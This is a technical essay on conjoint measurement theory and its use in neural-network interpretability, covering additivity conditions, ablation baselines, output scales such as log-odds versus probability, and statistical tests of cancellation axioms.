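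1. With B at 0, the outputs at successive marks would keep rising but stay below the output at some fixed strength of A. They would therefore approach a limit.
2. With B at 0.2, each mark gives the same output as the next mark does with B at 0. These outputs would approach the same limit.
3. Infinitely many marks between 0 and 1 must crowd around some strength s. By continuity, B's step would then have no effect when A is at s.
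4. But B's step does have an effect when A is at 0, so B would not be independent of A.

Continuity and independence therefore imply the Archimedean condition here, and the experimenter doesn't need a separate test for it.

### What a third component makes possible

With three or more factors, the Thomsen condition follows from joint independence and solvability. To see why, add a component C and find the strength at which its first step matches the first steps of A and B. Write (1, 2, 0) for A at its first mark, B at its second and C at zero. Then:

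1. (1, 2, 0) ~ (0, 2, 1), because we can exchange A's first step for C's without changing the output, whatever the level of B.
2. (0, 2, 1) ~ (2, 0, 1), because two steps of B match two steps of A, whatever the level of C.
3. (2, 0, 1) ~ (2, 1, 0), because we can exchange C's first step for B's, whatever the level of A.

Each line uses joint independence, with a different component held fixed. The first and last combinations therefore match, which the two-factor construction did not establish.

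Bouyssou and Pirlot give the general result. If at least three factors affect the output and restricted solvability holds for all of them, an order has an additive representation exactly when it satisfies joint independence and the Archimedean condition. Double cancellation and every longer cancellation condition then follow.

On/off designs can't use this shortcut because C's only step, from off to on, will rarely match any step in A or B. Joint independence isn't enough in these designs, since the order on five components that Kraft, Pratt and Seidenberg found satisfies it but has no additive representation. Conder and Slinko recall that Leonard Savage obtained a positive result for probability in 1954 by assuming that one can divide the possibilities into any number of equally likely events. A similar assumption fails for ten attention heads, which can't be divided into arbitrarily many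 equal parts.

An experimenter may only need to vary two heads continuously and can switch the rest on or off. *Additive Utilities When Some Components Are Solvable And Others Are Not* proves that, with three or more factors, solvability on two of them can be enough, because an additive representation of those two extends to the others. But *Two Factor Conjoint Measurement With One Solvable Component* shows that when there are only two factors and only one is adjustable, cancellation conditions of every length are needed in general. Luce and Narens found that weakening solvability changes the results substantially, though they had once thought it was largely a technical matter.

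### Which statements survive

When solvability and the other conditions hold, the experimenter has very little freedom left in assigning numbers. Every step in a standard sequence must have the same size, so the only choices are that size and the number at each factor's starting level. The uniqueness theorem states that if f and g are one additive representation, every other one has the form

f′ = αf + β₁ and g′ = αg + β₂, where α > 0.

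With more factors, each has its own constant β, but all share one α. Temperature scales can vary in the same way, since Celsius and Fahrenheit differ in both unit and zero point.

A statement about contributions is meaningful in this sense if it is true in every permitted representation or false in every one. Comparisons of removal costs pass this test:

[f′(on) − f′(off)] / [g′(on) − g′(off)] = [f(on) − f(off)] / [g(on) − g(off)].

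Subtracting one of a part's numbers from another removes β₁ or β₂, and dividing one such difference by another removes α. But a part's share of the total depends on β₁ and β₂. Suppose A and B have the numbers 2 and 3 when they are on, so that A seems to supply 40% of the total. Adding 1 to all of A's numbers gives an equally valid representation, in which A's share is 3 out of 6, or 50%.

| Statement | Same in every representation? |
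|---|---|
| Removing A costs twice what removing B costs | Yes |
| Removing A costs 1.5 | No, it depends on the unit |
| A's number when on is higher than B's when on | No, it depends on both zero points |
| A supplies 40% of the behavior | No, it depends on both zero points |
| A supplies 40% of the change from both off to both on | Yes |

The last two rows suggest a simple fix, which is to state the baseline. A percentage is meaningful if it refers to the change from that baseline. Readers can't assume which baseline was used, because zero ablation and mean ablation are both common ways to turn a part off.

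### Forty percent or two thirds

Suppose we put A and B in three states each: their normal output, their average output and zero. The log-odds are:

| Log-odds | B zero | B average | B normal |
|---|---|---|---|
| A zero | 0 | 2.25 | 3 |
| A average | 0.5 | 2.75 | 3.5 |
| A normal | 2 | 4.25 | 5 |

This table is perfectly additive. Zeroing A causes a drop of 2 and zeroing B causes a drop of 3, so A accounts for 40% of the change from both zeroed to both normal. Replacing A with its average causes a drop of 1.5 and replacing B with its average causes a drop of 0.75, so A accounts for two thirds of the change when averages are the baseline.

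Both percentages are correct. Most of B's contribution is present in its average output, so mean ablation leaves it in place, but most of A's contribution is specific to this prompt. The relative effect of removing A and B also depends on the method of removal. Zeroing A has two thirds the effect of zeroing B, while replacing A with its average has twice the effect of doing the same to B. The uniqueness theorem preserves both ratios, which can differ because they refer to different pairs of levels.

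The percentages disagree only because their baselines differ, since each replacement has the same effect in every row or column. In the name-mover heads, Shapley values and single-ablation effects disagreed because the effects depended on which other heads were on. A researcher might use averages as the baseline to learn why the model favors this answer more than it does on a typical prompt. Direct logit attribution implicitly uses zero as the baseline, since a component that adds a zero vector gets a score of zero.

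### Strengths the network never reaches

Continuous scaling makes exact matches possible, but the strengths needed may be artificial. Bouyssou and Pirlot describe a similar problem in decision analysis, where standard sequences require people to judge imaginary options, which are harder to judge than real ones. A network can compute an output for an artificial state as easily as for any other, but that output may reveal little about how the network normally works.

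One defense of scaling is that intermediate strengths can help the experimenter measure the distance from on to off, even if the network never operates at those strengths. But this works only if they give consistent results. If the Thomsen condition fails at these artificial strengths, the experimenter can't use them to measure that distance.

Additivity can be checked by measuring the same change in A along two routes. An experimenter could move A's output in a straight line from its normal value to its replacement, then repeat the measurement along a route that passes through A's output on a third prompt. If the components add across all these states, the uniqueness theorem implies that both routes give the same ratio between the effect of removing A and the effect of removing B. If the ratios differ and the matches are precise enough, additivity fails somewhere among the states on the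 two routes.

The experimenter can also avoid artificial strengths by using outputs that each component produces on real prompts, although the combination of outputs may still be one that no prompt produces. Exact matches will be rare with these outputs, but Krantz and colleagues explain that clear inequalities can support an approximate standard sequence. If the levels are close enough together to show that removing A has between 1.9 and 2.1 times the effect of removing B, the experimenter can say "about twice". Narens also studied how sequences of finite structures approximate infinite ones.

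## Whether an interaction depends on the output scale

Adjusting one component until it matches another gives the same result whether the experimenter records odds or log-odds. Reports of interactions in networks usually rest instead on a mixed difference computed on whatever scale the experimenter recorded, and this difference can shrink, vanish or change sign when the scale changes. An interaction is removable if some monotone rescaling of the behavior measure makes it disappear.

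### Forgetting, driving and reaction times

Psychologists met this problem decades ago. *On interpretation of interactions* (Loftus, 1978) describes a hypothetical memory experiment in which people recall items after 5 or 20 seconds, under two conditions. The probability of a correct answer drops further in the worse condition. Whether people forget faster there depends on how the quality of the stored information changes, which the experiment doesn't measure. Loftus draws four curves that could link quality to the probability of a correct answer, all compatible with the data. On two of them, quality also falls faster in the worse condition. On another it falls equally in both, and on the last it falls faster in the better condition.

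In a two-by-two table, an interaction survives every monotone rescaling only if it violates independence, meaning that one factor's effect reverses or disappears at some level of the other. Loftus adds that in larger tables, an interaction can also survive by violating double cancellation. Loftus also points out that if both factors have an effect, a table that is additive on one scale may not be additive on another, so the absence of an interaction can depend on the scale too.

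*On the interpretation of removable interactions* (Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues, 2011) borrows an example from Loftus. On a 100 km trip, driving 10 km/h faster saves 30 minutes if the original speed was 40 km/h, but only about 14 minutes if it was 60. Reaction times behave similarly under a standard model of decisions, in which a person accumulates evidence until it reaches a threshold. In that model, a change from 300 to 350 milliseconds reflects a much larger change in the rate of accumulation than a change from 600 to 650 does.

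Few psychologists seem to know this. Wagenmakers and colleagues showed 100 students and faculty members hypothetical results with a removable interaction, and only four recognized that it was removable. None of 14 popular introductory statistics textbooks mentioned the issue. The 2008 volume of the journal *Psychology and Aging* contained 66 significant two-by-two interactions, of which four were clearly nonremovable and 20 were removable. In the remaining 42, one factor appeared to have no effect at one level of the other factor. Wagenmakers and colleagues call these "borderline" because a task that is too easy or too hard can hide a small effect and produce the same pattern.

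### Two components that each add 2

The same thing happens with a network's log-odds and probabilities. Suppose a model chooses between two answers, and components A and B each add 2 to the log-odds of the right one. The probability of the right answer is 1/(1 + e^(−L)), where L is its log-odds.

| | Neither on | A on | B on | Both on | Mixed difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-odds, easier prompt | 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 0 |
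| Probability, easier prompt | 0.50 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.98 | −0.28 |
| Log-odds, harder prompt | −4 | −2 | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| Probability, harder prompt | 0.02 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.50 | +0.28 |

Someone who recorded only probabilities might describe A and B as redundant on the easier prompt and dependent on each other on the harder one, even though their contributions to the log-odds are the same on both. On a prompt that starts at log-odds of −2, the probabilities are 0.12, 0.50, 0.50 and 0.88, and the mixed difference is zero on both scales.

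Accuracy distorts the table more. On a single prompt, a model that always picks the likelier answer is right whenever the log-odds are above 0. If they start at −3, only switching on both components gives the right answer, as in an AND gate. If they start at −1, either component is enough, as in an OR gate. Accuracy gives the same value to cells with different log-odds, so it isn't the strictly monotone rescaling needed here. These ties can make two additive components violate independence.

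Rounding can also create ties. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) trained a classifier of users' intents on text with planted evidence. A single decisive word made the probability of its intent round to 1 in single precision, so further evidence had no visible effect on it. The differences were still visible on the log-odds scale. When the classifier needed two words together, each word alone moved the log-odds by a median of 2.4, and the joint term was about 17.

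### The mixed difference as a test

Once an experimenter has chosen a scale, additivity requires every mixed difference in the table to be zero. If one factor has m levels and the other has n, it is enough to check (m − 1)(n − 1) of these differences, because the rest follow by addition. A three-by-three table, for example, needs four checks.

This requirement is stricter than that of an ordinal test, and it gives the interaction a size in known units. If the interaction is nonzero, the parts might still add on another scale, and only ordinal tests can determine whether they do.

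When the strengths a and b of two components vary smoothly, we can see how the tests are related. Let y be the output, and let subscripts denote derivatives, so that y_ab measures the interaction at a point. After a rescaling M, the interaction becomes

M′(y) · y_ab + M″(y) · y_a · y_b.

The first term is the old interaction, stretched. The second comes from the curvature of the new scale and is nonzero wherever the scale bends and both components have an effect. To remove the interaction, the terms must cancel everywhere, which requires

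M″(y)/M′(y) = −y_ab/(y_a · y_b).

The left side depends only on the output, so the interaction is removable only if the ratio on the right is the same at every pair of strengths that gives the same output. For the network with output A + B + AB, y_ab/(y_a · y_b) is 1/(1 + y), which meets this condition. For A + B + A²B, the output is 1 both at A = 1, B = 0 and at A = 0, B = 1, but the ratio is 1 at the first pair and 0 at the second. Only the AB interaction is removable, which agrees with the matching experiment.

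Curvature also limits how far a patching experiment can depart from additivity. Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove that the mixed difference between a component and everything that bypasses it is at most the product of how far the component's output moves, how far the bypass moves, and the maximum curvature of the map from the residual stream to the behavior measure. The behavior measure is part of that map, so replacing log-odds with probability changes the curvature even though the network is the same.

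The resulting interactions can change which attention heads look important. Noising and denoising differ by exactly this mixed difference, so Vaidyanathan and colleagues compared how the two methods rank the heads. On subject–verb agreement, where the clean and corrupted prompts differ by one word, the rank correlation was 0.996. With less similar prompts, it fell as low as 0.15 for indirect object identification in GPT-2 medium and 0.10 for a task about comparing years in GPT-2 XL.

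### Training an interaction away

Di Cecco (2026), in *The Quadrilateral Loss*, uses the mixed difference as a training penalty. The factors here are a network's input features rather than its internal components. Take two data points, x and z, and exchange their values of feature i to make two new points. The penalty for this pair is the square of

Qᵢ = f(x) − f(x with z's feature i) − f(z with x's feature i) + f(z),

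where f is the network's output. The four points form the corners of a quadrilateral. If f is a sum of separate functions of the features, each term appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and Qᵢ is zero.

The converse also holds if Qᵢ is zero for every feature and every pair of points, including all combinations of feature values. For a fixed reference point z, Qᵢ = 0 means that replacing feature i of x with its value in z changes the output by an amount that depends only on x's value of that feature. Replacing every feature this way, one at a time, changes the output from f(x) to f(z), so f(x) must equal a constant plus one term for each feature.

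A mixed derivative would miss many of these interactions. ReLU networks are piecewise linear, so their mixed derivatives are zero almost everywhere, and the interactions occur at the boundaries between pieces. The quadrilateral spans those boundaries and requires only four runs of the network.

Qᵢ is also related to Shapley values through the Shapley-GAM (generalized additive model), which writes f as a sum of terms, one for every set of features. Di Cecco shows that averaging Qᵢ over all partner points z gives the sum of the interaction terms that include feature i. If all the interaction terms are zero, only single-feature functions remain, and each feature's Shapley value equals that feature's function up to a constant.

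The main experiment predicted house prices in 20,433 Californian districts from eight features. A weak penalty removed 91% of the average squared Q, from 0.855 to 0.073, while the test error rose only from 0.370 to 0.378. Removing nearly all of it raised the error to 0.470. On a smaller wine dataset, a moderate penalty reduced the error in all ten runs. Across six datasets, one standard setting removed between 74% and 98% of the interaction.

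The size of a feature's interactions early in training, before the penalty, only weakly predicted how much of them remained afterward. The rank correlation between the two averaged 0.25 over 20 runs. In one run on the housing data, the interactions of latitude and longitude started out largest but fell more than a thousandfold, while those of average household occupancy started out smallest, fell by a factor of six and ended up largest.

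Di Cecco calls an interaction "removable" if training can remove it with little loss of accuracy, whereas here the word means that rescaling the output removes it. Training produces a new network with less interaction, while rescaling changes only how we read the existing network's output. Neither kind of removal implies the other. Taking logarithms makes a product of positive features additive without any training. No rescaling makes an XOR additive, but training with a strong enough penalty can still remove the interaction, although the network then gives wrong answers.

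The penalty also requires choosing a scale. For yes-or-no predictions, Di Cecco applies it to the log-odds. On two medical datasets, this removed 99.7% of the interaction in log-odds and improved the predictions. The same penalty on probabilities would generally favor a different network. All these experiments used small networks and tables of data, so we can't infer from them how much training away interactions between attention heads would hurt performance.

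### The dispute over logits

The psychologists Loftus discussed did not know how memory quality becomes a probability of recall, whereas interpretability researchers know exactly how logits become probabilities and can convert one into the other. Interpretability researchers disagree instead about which scale a claim of additivity should refer to.

The main argument for measuring logits is that components add vectors to the residual stream, which the unembedding maps linearly to logits. *Answer, Assemble, Ace* (2024), a study of how language models answer multiple-choice questions, makes this argument, with the proviso that no normalization comes in between.

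Logits also have no upper or lower limit. *Instruction Capacity* (2026), which measures how models perform as their load of instructions grows, models the logit because a sum of contributions can fall outside the 0-to-1 range of a probability. Adding Δ to the log-odds always multiplies the odds by e^Δ. Changing the sampling temperature, which controls how random a model's choices are, multiplies all log-odds by the same number. Additive log-odds therefore stay additive at every temperature, but additive probabilities generally don't.

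The argument from mechanism is limited because it covers only the network's last step, and normalization intervenes even there. Earlier in the network, components' outputs depend on one another. The evidence is accordingly mixed. *Model Hypnosis* (2026) found that the effects of cues in a prompt were largely additive in logits, while Gong and colleagues found that the joint effect of ablating name-mover heads and their backups was far from additive on the same scale.

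A second objection is that people encounter a model's answers, not its logits. Suppose the "right answer" in the harder prompt above is harmful. Out of 1,000 samples, the model gives about 18 harmful answers with neither component on, 119 with either one, and 500 with both. Each component alone adds about 100 harmful answers, but together they add about 480. The statement that A and B don't interact is true of the log-odds, but it would badly mislead anyone counting harmful answers.

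*Between Hi-Fi and MMI* (Van Santen, Rosseel and Marinazzo, 2026) shows how much results on the log-odds and probability scales can differ for an AND gate, which outputs 1 only if both inputs are 1. Suppose the log-odds of a 1 are β(x₁ + x₂ − 1.5), which is additive for every β. As β grows, the probability of a 1 approaches 1 when both inputs are 1 and 0 otherwise, so a perfect AND gate is the limit of a model with no interaction in log-odds. On the probability scale, the best sum of a function of x₁ and a function of x₂ leaves a variance of 1/16 unexplained.

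The result also depends on where noise enters. Flipping a perfect AND gate's output 10% of the time gives log-odds of −2.2 in three cells and 2.2 in the fourth, so the mixed difference is 4.4. An ordinal test can distinguish the noisy gates without a choice between log-odds and probability. The flipped gate violates independence because three of its cells are tied and the fourth is higher, while the model with a finite β keeps its cells in an additive order.

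The objection that rescaling can't answer concerns the choice of answers to compare. Suppose a model gives logits of 1 to "Bob", 0 to "Alice" and 3 to "the", and a component adds 1 to "Bob" and 1.5 to "Alice":

| | Component off | Component on |
|---|---|---|
| Log-odds of Bob against Alice | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Log-odds of Bob against "the" | −2.0 | −1.0 |
| Probability of Bob | 0.11 | 0.23 |

The component hurts "Bob" by one measure and helps it by the other two. So with more than two possible answers, converting log-odds to a probability is not a monotone rescaling and can change the order of the cells. Every cancellation condition may hold for one pair of answers but not for another. Log-odds are a sensible default for questions about mechanism, but an experimenter still has to justify the choice of pair, and a result for one pair doesn't carry over to the whole output.

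### What the choice has done to patching results

Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, measured the same experiments in both probability and log-odds. They gave GPT-2 XL prompts such as "The Eiffel Tower is in", corrupted the subject, and restored MLP outputs at different positions. When they replaced the subject with a similar one, the total effect at the subject's last token was 4.33 times that at its middle tokens in probability, but only 1.22 times in log-odds. When they corrupted the subject with random noise instead, the ratios were 1.74 and 0.77, so the last token had the larger effect in probability but the smaller effect in log-odds.

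Probability can also miss components that work against the right answer. GPT-2 small has two heads that lower its performance on the Alice and Bob task. In the corrupted runs, the right name had an average probability of 0.03, so restoring a harmful head could lower it by at most 0.03. The threshold for detection was about −0.027, and one of the two heads was missed because it scored −0.022. The log-odds detected both heads. Zhang and Nanda generally recommend against using probability for this reason.

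*Answer, Assemble, Ace* agrees that logits are better at revealing such components but also reports probabilities, because they show how an answer compares with the rest of the vocabulary.

Someone looking for the layer that determines a model's answer could pick a different one depending on whether they plot log-odds, probability or rank. In an example from *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024), log-odds rise modestly around layer 17, but probability jumps there. The rank of the right answer jumps around layer 15, where its logit overtakes those of competitors, and does not show the other changes.

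Accuracy can hide large effects. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) notes that a patch may remove about half of the log-odds in favor of a name while changing almost none of the model's predictions. If the model started with a comfortable margin, half of it is enough to keep the same prediction. Accuracy is therefore useful for checking whether the model will still answer correctly, but it is a poor measure of which parts contribute.

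### Letting the data choose the scale

Instead of choosing a scale in advance, an analyst can search for the monotone rescaling on which a sum fits best. Joseph Kruskal proposed this in 1965, using the rescaling that leaves the smallest squared error after an additive fit. Perline and colleagues describe a program by Kruskal that measures this error as "stress":

stress = √( Σ [M(y) − fitted sum]² / Σ M(y)² ).

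The sums run over the cells of the table, and each fitted sum is a row effect plus a column effect. One way to reduce the stress is to alternate between two fits:

1. Fit row and column effects to the current rescaled outputs.
2. Move the rescaled outputs as close as possible to the fitted sums without reversing the observed order. If two neighboring outputs have fitted sums of 3 and 2, in the wrong order, both become 2.5.
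3. Restore the overall spread of the values, so that they can't all shrink to the same number, and repeat until the stress stops falling.

Step 2 can hide a failure of additivity because it allows different outputs to become equal. For example, the three-by-three table that failed double cancellation has ranks 1, 2, 6 in the top row, 3, 4, 7 in the middle and 5, 8, 9 at the bottom. Suppose both components contribute 0, 1 and 2 at their three strengths. The sums, in order of rank, are 0, 1, 1, 2, 2, 2, 3, 3 and 4. They never decrease, so the stress is zero, although the table has no additive representation. The fit reaches zero by giving equal values to the cells that contradict each other. Interpreting a low stress therefore requires checking how many distinct outputs the rescaling has merged.

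Perline and colleagues compared this approach with a fixed log-odds scale on the records of 490 released prisoners, scored on nine yes-or-no items such as employment history. Although the search did not assume a logarithmic scale, its estimates correlated with the log-odds estimates at 0.997 for groups of people and 0.985 for items. But in a separate test, six of the nine items had different values for people with low and high scores. An additive model doesn't allow this, so agreement between two scales is not evidence that the parts add on either one.

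Fitting the scale also makes any later test for interactions less trustworthy. Birnbaum (1982) questioned a proposal to fit a separate rescaling to each repetition of an experiment and then test for interactions without accounting for the fitting. The rescaling has already removed as much of the interaction as it can, so a small remaining interaction is small partly because of the fitting.

Geneticists fit a smoother version of the same idea. In a global epistasis model, each mutation adds a fixed amount to a hidden trait, and a single curve, often S-shaped, turns the trait into the measured outcome. The geneticist estimates the curve and the contributions together from many genotypes. An interaction that the curve can't explain suggests an effect specific to particular mutations. An interpretability researcher could do the same with components and log-odds. A curve with few parameters can't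 merge arbitrary cells, and the fitted model can be tested on combinations left out of the fit.

A good fit still wouldn't show that the components work separately. The two nearly redundant components from earlier gave outputs of 0 with neither component, 0.9 with either one alone, and 0.99 with both. If we replace each output y with −log₁₀(1 − y), these become 0, 1 and 2, so the two contributions add exactly. The rescaling removes the interaction from the table, but one component still makes up 90% of what the other fails to supply.

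### Averaging over prompts

Researchers usually average over many prompts before looking for interactions, and the average can follow a pattern that no single prompt follows. The two prompts in the earlier table have mixed differences of −0.28 and +0.28 in probability. These cancel when the prompts are averaged, giving probabilities of 0.26, 0.50, 0.50 and 0.74 and a mixed difference of zero. Converting the averages back to log-odds gives −1.05, 0, 0 and 1.05, so each component seems to add 1.05, about half of the 2 that it adds on each prompt.

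Averaging can also create an interaction that no rescaling removes. Suppose B adds 4 to the log-odds on two prompts, while A adds 2 on one and subtracts 2 on the other. The prompts start at −1 and −5:

| Probability of the right answer | Neither on | A on | B on | Both on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt where A helps | 0.27 | 0.73 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| Prompt where A hurts | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.27 | 0.05 |
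| Average | 0.14 | 0.37 | 0.61 | 0.52 |

On each prompt, the effects of A and B add exactly in log-odds. But when probabilities are averaged over the two prompts, A raises the average when B is off and lowers it when B is on, which violates independence. This happens because B moves the probability on one prompt close to 1, where A can't raise it much further, and moves the probability on the other into a range where A can lower it substantially.

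Averaging the log-odds instead would prevent this reversal. The mixed difference of an average is the average of the mixed differences, so if every prompt is additive in log-odds, the average is too. But A's effects of 2 and −2 would cancel, so A would seem to have no effect.

Prompts for the same task can use different parts of a network. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, identified the important connections in GPT-2 small for subject–verb agreement, separately for each prompt. The prompts' templates fell into two groups whose circuits had almost no overlap. In one case, a patch based on another prompt's circuit encouraged singular verbs when it should have encouraged plural ones.

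Many patching studies divide by each prompt's total effect before averaging. This creates another problem, because a few prompts with total effects near zero can dominate the average. Wu and colleagues examined a score that compares a circuit's behavior with the full model's and divides by the full model's behavior. A perfect circuit scores 0, but on one prompt the score reached about 80. Extreme scores came mostly from prompts on which the full model's behavior was close to zero, so the division inflated ordinary errors.

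Search-engine research illustrates how much the scale can affect averaged results. In *Towards Meaningful Statements in IR Evaluation*, Ferrante, Ferro and Fuhr (2021) replaced the values of common performance measures with their rank positions before comparing systems across queries. This preserved the order of the values but changed, on average, 25% of the decisions about which systems differed significantly.

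*Instruction Capacity* accounts for differences between prompts by giving each request its own normally distributed shift in log-odds and calculating the overall success rate only at the end. This would recover the correct contribution of 2 for both components in the first example, where the prompts differ only in their starting points. It wouldn't help in the second example, because a shift can't represent a component that helps on one prompt and hurts on another. An experimenter therefore needs to check the direction of each component's effect on each prompt before pooling the results.

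## Noise, ties and what tests on people have shown

Even on a single prompt, an experimenter may not know the exact order of the cells. If the behavior measure comes from sampled answers or human judgments, each cell's value has a margin of error, and cells with similar values can appear in the wrong order. Suppose the true log-odds of two cells are 0.1 apart and each measurement has a standard error of 0.1. The difference then has a standard error of about 0.14, and the cells appear in the wrong order 24% of the time. If the true values are equal, either cell is equally likely to measure higher.

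The cancellation conditions don't allow for this, and a large table involves many comparisons. With 1,000 independent comparisons, each with a 1% chance of error, the chance that all of them are right is about 1 in 23,000. The problem would be worse with ten on/off components. If their 1,024 combinations span 10 logits, neighbors in the ranking are 0.01 logits apart on average. With a standard error of 0.1, many neighbors would swap places, and the linear program would almost certainly report a contradiction even if the components added perfectly.

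Luce called structure and variability two sides of one problem that nobody had fully formulated. Statisticians assume a form for the numbers and study the noise around it, while measurement theorists derive the numbers from an ordering but have no good account of noise. The methods below all try to combine the two approaches by testing whether the data could plausibly have come from some set of true values that satisfies the conditions.

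### Order-restricted tests

Karabatsos (2005), in *The exchangeable multinomial model as an approach to testing deterministic axioms*, traces these methods to a likelihood-ratio test that Geoffrey Iverson and Jean-Claude Falmagne published in 1985. The test assumes that each response is an independent draw with a fixed probability. The analyst first restates the condition in terms of probabilities, so that "this pair is louder" becomes "the listener picks this pair at least half the time". The rest takes three steps:

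1. Find the probabilities that make the data most likely, with no restriction.
2. Find the probabilities that make the data most likely among those that satisfy the condition.
3. Double the difference between the two log-likelihoods. A large result counts as a violation.

Suppose independence requires the right answer to be at least as probable in cell 2 as in cell 1. In 100 samples from each, the model answers correctly 52 times in cell 1 and 48 times in cell 2. These counts are in the wrong order, but independence allows a probability of 50% in both cells, which fits the counts almost as well as the observed rates do, so the statistic is only 0.32. If the counts were 60 and 40, it would be 8.05.

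Choosing the cutoff is difficult because the usual theory of likelihood ratios covers equalities but not inequalities. Heck and Davis-Stober (2018) point this out in *Multinomial Models with Linear Inequality Constraints* and cite a 2009 paper by Davis-Stober on the problem. In the example, if the two probabilities are truly equal, about half of all experiments give the permitted order and a statistic of zero. Only the other half can produce a false alarm, so a 5% false-alarm rate requires a cutoff of 2.71 instead of the usual 3.84. With several inequalities, the right cutoff depends on which of them are close to being equalities, which the analyst doesn't know.

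The analyst also has to decide what causes the noise. Heck and Davis-Stober describe two possibilities. In the first, a single order is true throughout and people make occasional errors, at a rate below some limit such as 20%. In the second, people make no errors but the true order changes from one occasion to the next. If a person chooses each of two options half the time, those choices contradict the first account but may fit the second.

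### Bayesian tests

Karabatsos's 2005 method works directly with patterns of responses. Double cancellation involves three comparisons, each of which can go either way, so there are eight possible patterns, two of which violate the condition. The method assumes that responses within a group are exchangeable (their order carries no information) and estimates θ, the probability that a response pattern satisfies the condition.

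Karabatsos applied it to a table of word recall for 109 people, which the paper's tables label as simulated:

1. Each of the eight patterns starts with a weight of one half. This gives a total weight of 3 to the six permitted patterns and 1 to the two violations.
2. In the data, 88 of the 109 patterns satisfied double cancellation.
3. Before the data, the odds that θ was at least 0.75 were about 1.4 to 1. Afterward they were about 12 to 1.
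4. Dividing the second odds by the first gives a Bayes factor of 9. A value below 1/10 would have counted as decisive evidence against a θ that high.

The calculation can be repeated at any threshold, and the data rejected every threshold above 0.75 that Karabatsos tried. Karabatsos describes this as moderate support for double cancellation, which seems generous. Six of the eight patterns satisfy the condition, so if all eight were equally likely, arbitrary responses would already give a θ of 0.75, compared with the observed rate of 81%.

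An earlier method, published by Karabatsos in 2001, tests a whole table of proportions. *Detecting Violations of Unidimensionality by Order-Restricted Inference Methods* (Heene, Kyngdon and Sckopke, 2016) describes how it works for an ability test. The method groups test takers by total score. The two factors are score group and test item, and each cell holds the proportion of that group who answered that item correctly.

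The method assumes that the number of correct answers in each cell follows a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in a series of tosses of a biased coin. It also assumes, before seeing the data, that every table of probabilities in the required order is equally plausible. A computer starts from a random table in that order and changes one cell at a time. It draws each new value between those of the neighboring cells, so the order always holds, and accepts or rejects the value according to how well it fits the data. Heene and colleagues discarded the first 500 rounds and used several thousand more.

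The accepted values give a 95% range for each cell, and an observed proportion outside its range counts as a local violation. For an overall test, the computer simulates new data from the accepted tables. If the real data nearly always lie further from the accepted probabilities than the simulated data do, the order fails the test.

Heene and colleagues print a version of double cancellation that requires a one-step gain on the second factor always to outweigh a one-step loss on the first. Double cancellation itself doesn't require this, so a perfectly additive table could fail their version.

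*Evaluating the Equal-Interval Hypothesis with Test Score Scales* (Domingue, 2014) evaluated an improved version of the 2001 method. The software, *ConjointChecks* (Domingue, 2024), takes the number of correct answers and total answers in each cell. It checks either a random sample of three-by-three subtables or all those made of adjacent cells. For each subtable, it estimates the probabilities under single and double cancellation and flags observed proportions outside their 95% range. The main result is the percentage of checks that found a violation, with more weight on larger score groups.

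Domingue's check stops at double cancellation. Karabatsos (2017), in *On Bayesian Testing of Additive Conjoint Measurement Axioms Using Synthetic Likelihood*, proposes a single test for the entire hierarchy of cancellation conditions. The probability of the data under all these conditions at once has no convenient formula, so the method approximates it by simulation. It also accounts for uncertainty in the true order of the cells.

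### Whether the checks can tell additive data apart

Researchers can evaluate these methods on data whose source is known. They usually simulate additive data with the Rasch model, which Georg Rasch developed for ability tests. The model sets the log-odds of a correct answer equal to the person's ability minus the item's difficulty, so the true probabilities satisfy every cancellation condition.

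Heene and colleagues simulated tests of 30 items that mixed two separate abilities, with 100 datasets in each of 18 conditions. Karabatsos's 2001 method rejected single cancellation in every dataset. But it also rejected single cancellation in every dataset they simulated from the Rasch model. In those datasets, only 17% of the observed proportions fell within their 95% ranges with 250 people, and only 7% with 500.

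They suggest that the Rasch model may be at fault. A simpler explanation is that the procedure raised false alarms, since the probabilities behind the data satisfied single cancellation by construction. A test that rejects everything can't distinguish additive data from other data. Domingue's check barely distinguished the two conditions they tried, with a violation rate of 0.27 for Rasch data and 0.28 for data with two weakly related abilities.

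A violation rate therefore means little without a baseline. *Applying Bayesian checks of cancellation axioms for interval scaling in limited samples*, a recent simulation study of Domingue's method, builds a baseline by bootstrapping. In this kind of bootstrap, the analyst generates many artificial datasets in which the hypothesis is true, runs the check on each, and sees whether the real data produce an unusually high violation rate. The study simulated Rasch and non-Rasch responses and varied test length, the spread of item difficulties and how far the data departed from the Rasch model.

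The procedure had little power to detect the departures with 250 people but worked quite consistently with 1,000. Many psychological studies have samples closer to 250, and in those a pass would be only weak evidence that the scale is additive.

### Loudness in two ears

The best-known tests of additivity on people examine how a listener combines sounds from the two ears. In *Binaural Additivity of Loudness*, Levelt, Riemersma and Bunt (1972) used six sound levels in each ear, giving a table of 36 pairs. Two listeners repeatedly heard two pairs in succession and wrote down which was louder. One listener completed four rounds and the other completed two. Each round covered a soft, a medium and a loud range of levels, so the experiment produced 18 tables.

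Comparing every pair of cells would have taken too long, so Levelt and colleagues assumed that raising the level in either ear always makes a sound louder. They asked listeners to compare only pairs in which one sound had the higher level in the left ear and the other had the higher level in the right. This left 450 comparisons per table, including both orders of presentation. They ranked the cells by the number of comparisons each won, including the assumed wins. Each table allowed 400 tests of double cancellation. When the premises held, the conclusion failed in only 1.4% of cases, and most of these involved ties. Levelt and colleagues concluded that loudness adds across the ears.

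Gigerenzer and Strube (1983), in *Are There Limits to Binaural Additivity of Loudness?*, showed that the scoring had almost guaranteed this result. They calculated that the assumption had fixed 82.64% of the comparisons. That figure seems too high, because their total counts each pair of cells twice. The assumption fixed 405 of the 630 distinct pairs, or 64%. The assumed wins alone produce a table with no violations.

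We can see why by numbering the levels in each ear from 1 to 6. The assumption puts ij − 1 other cells below the cell in row i and column j, so the assumed scores follow the order of the product ij, which has an additive representation. If a listener ignores the sounds and answers every trade-off by flipping a coin, the wins from the coin flips cancel the ij term on average. The average total is then 7(i + j − 2), which is exactly additive.

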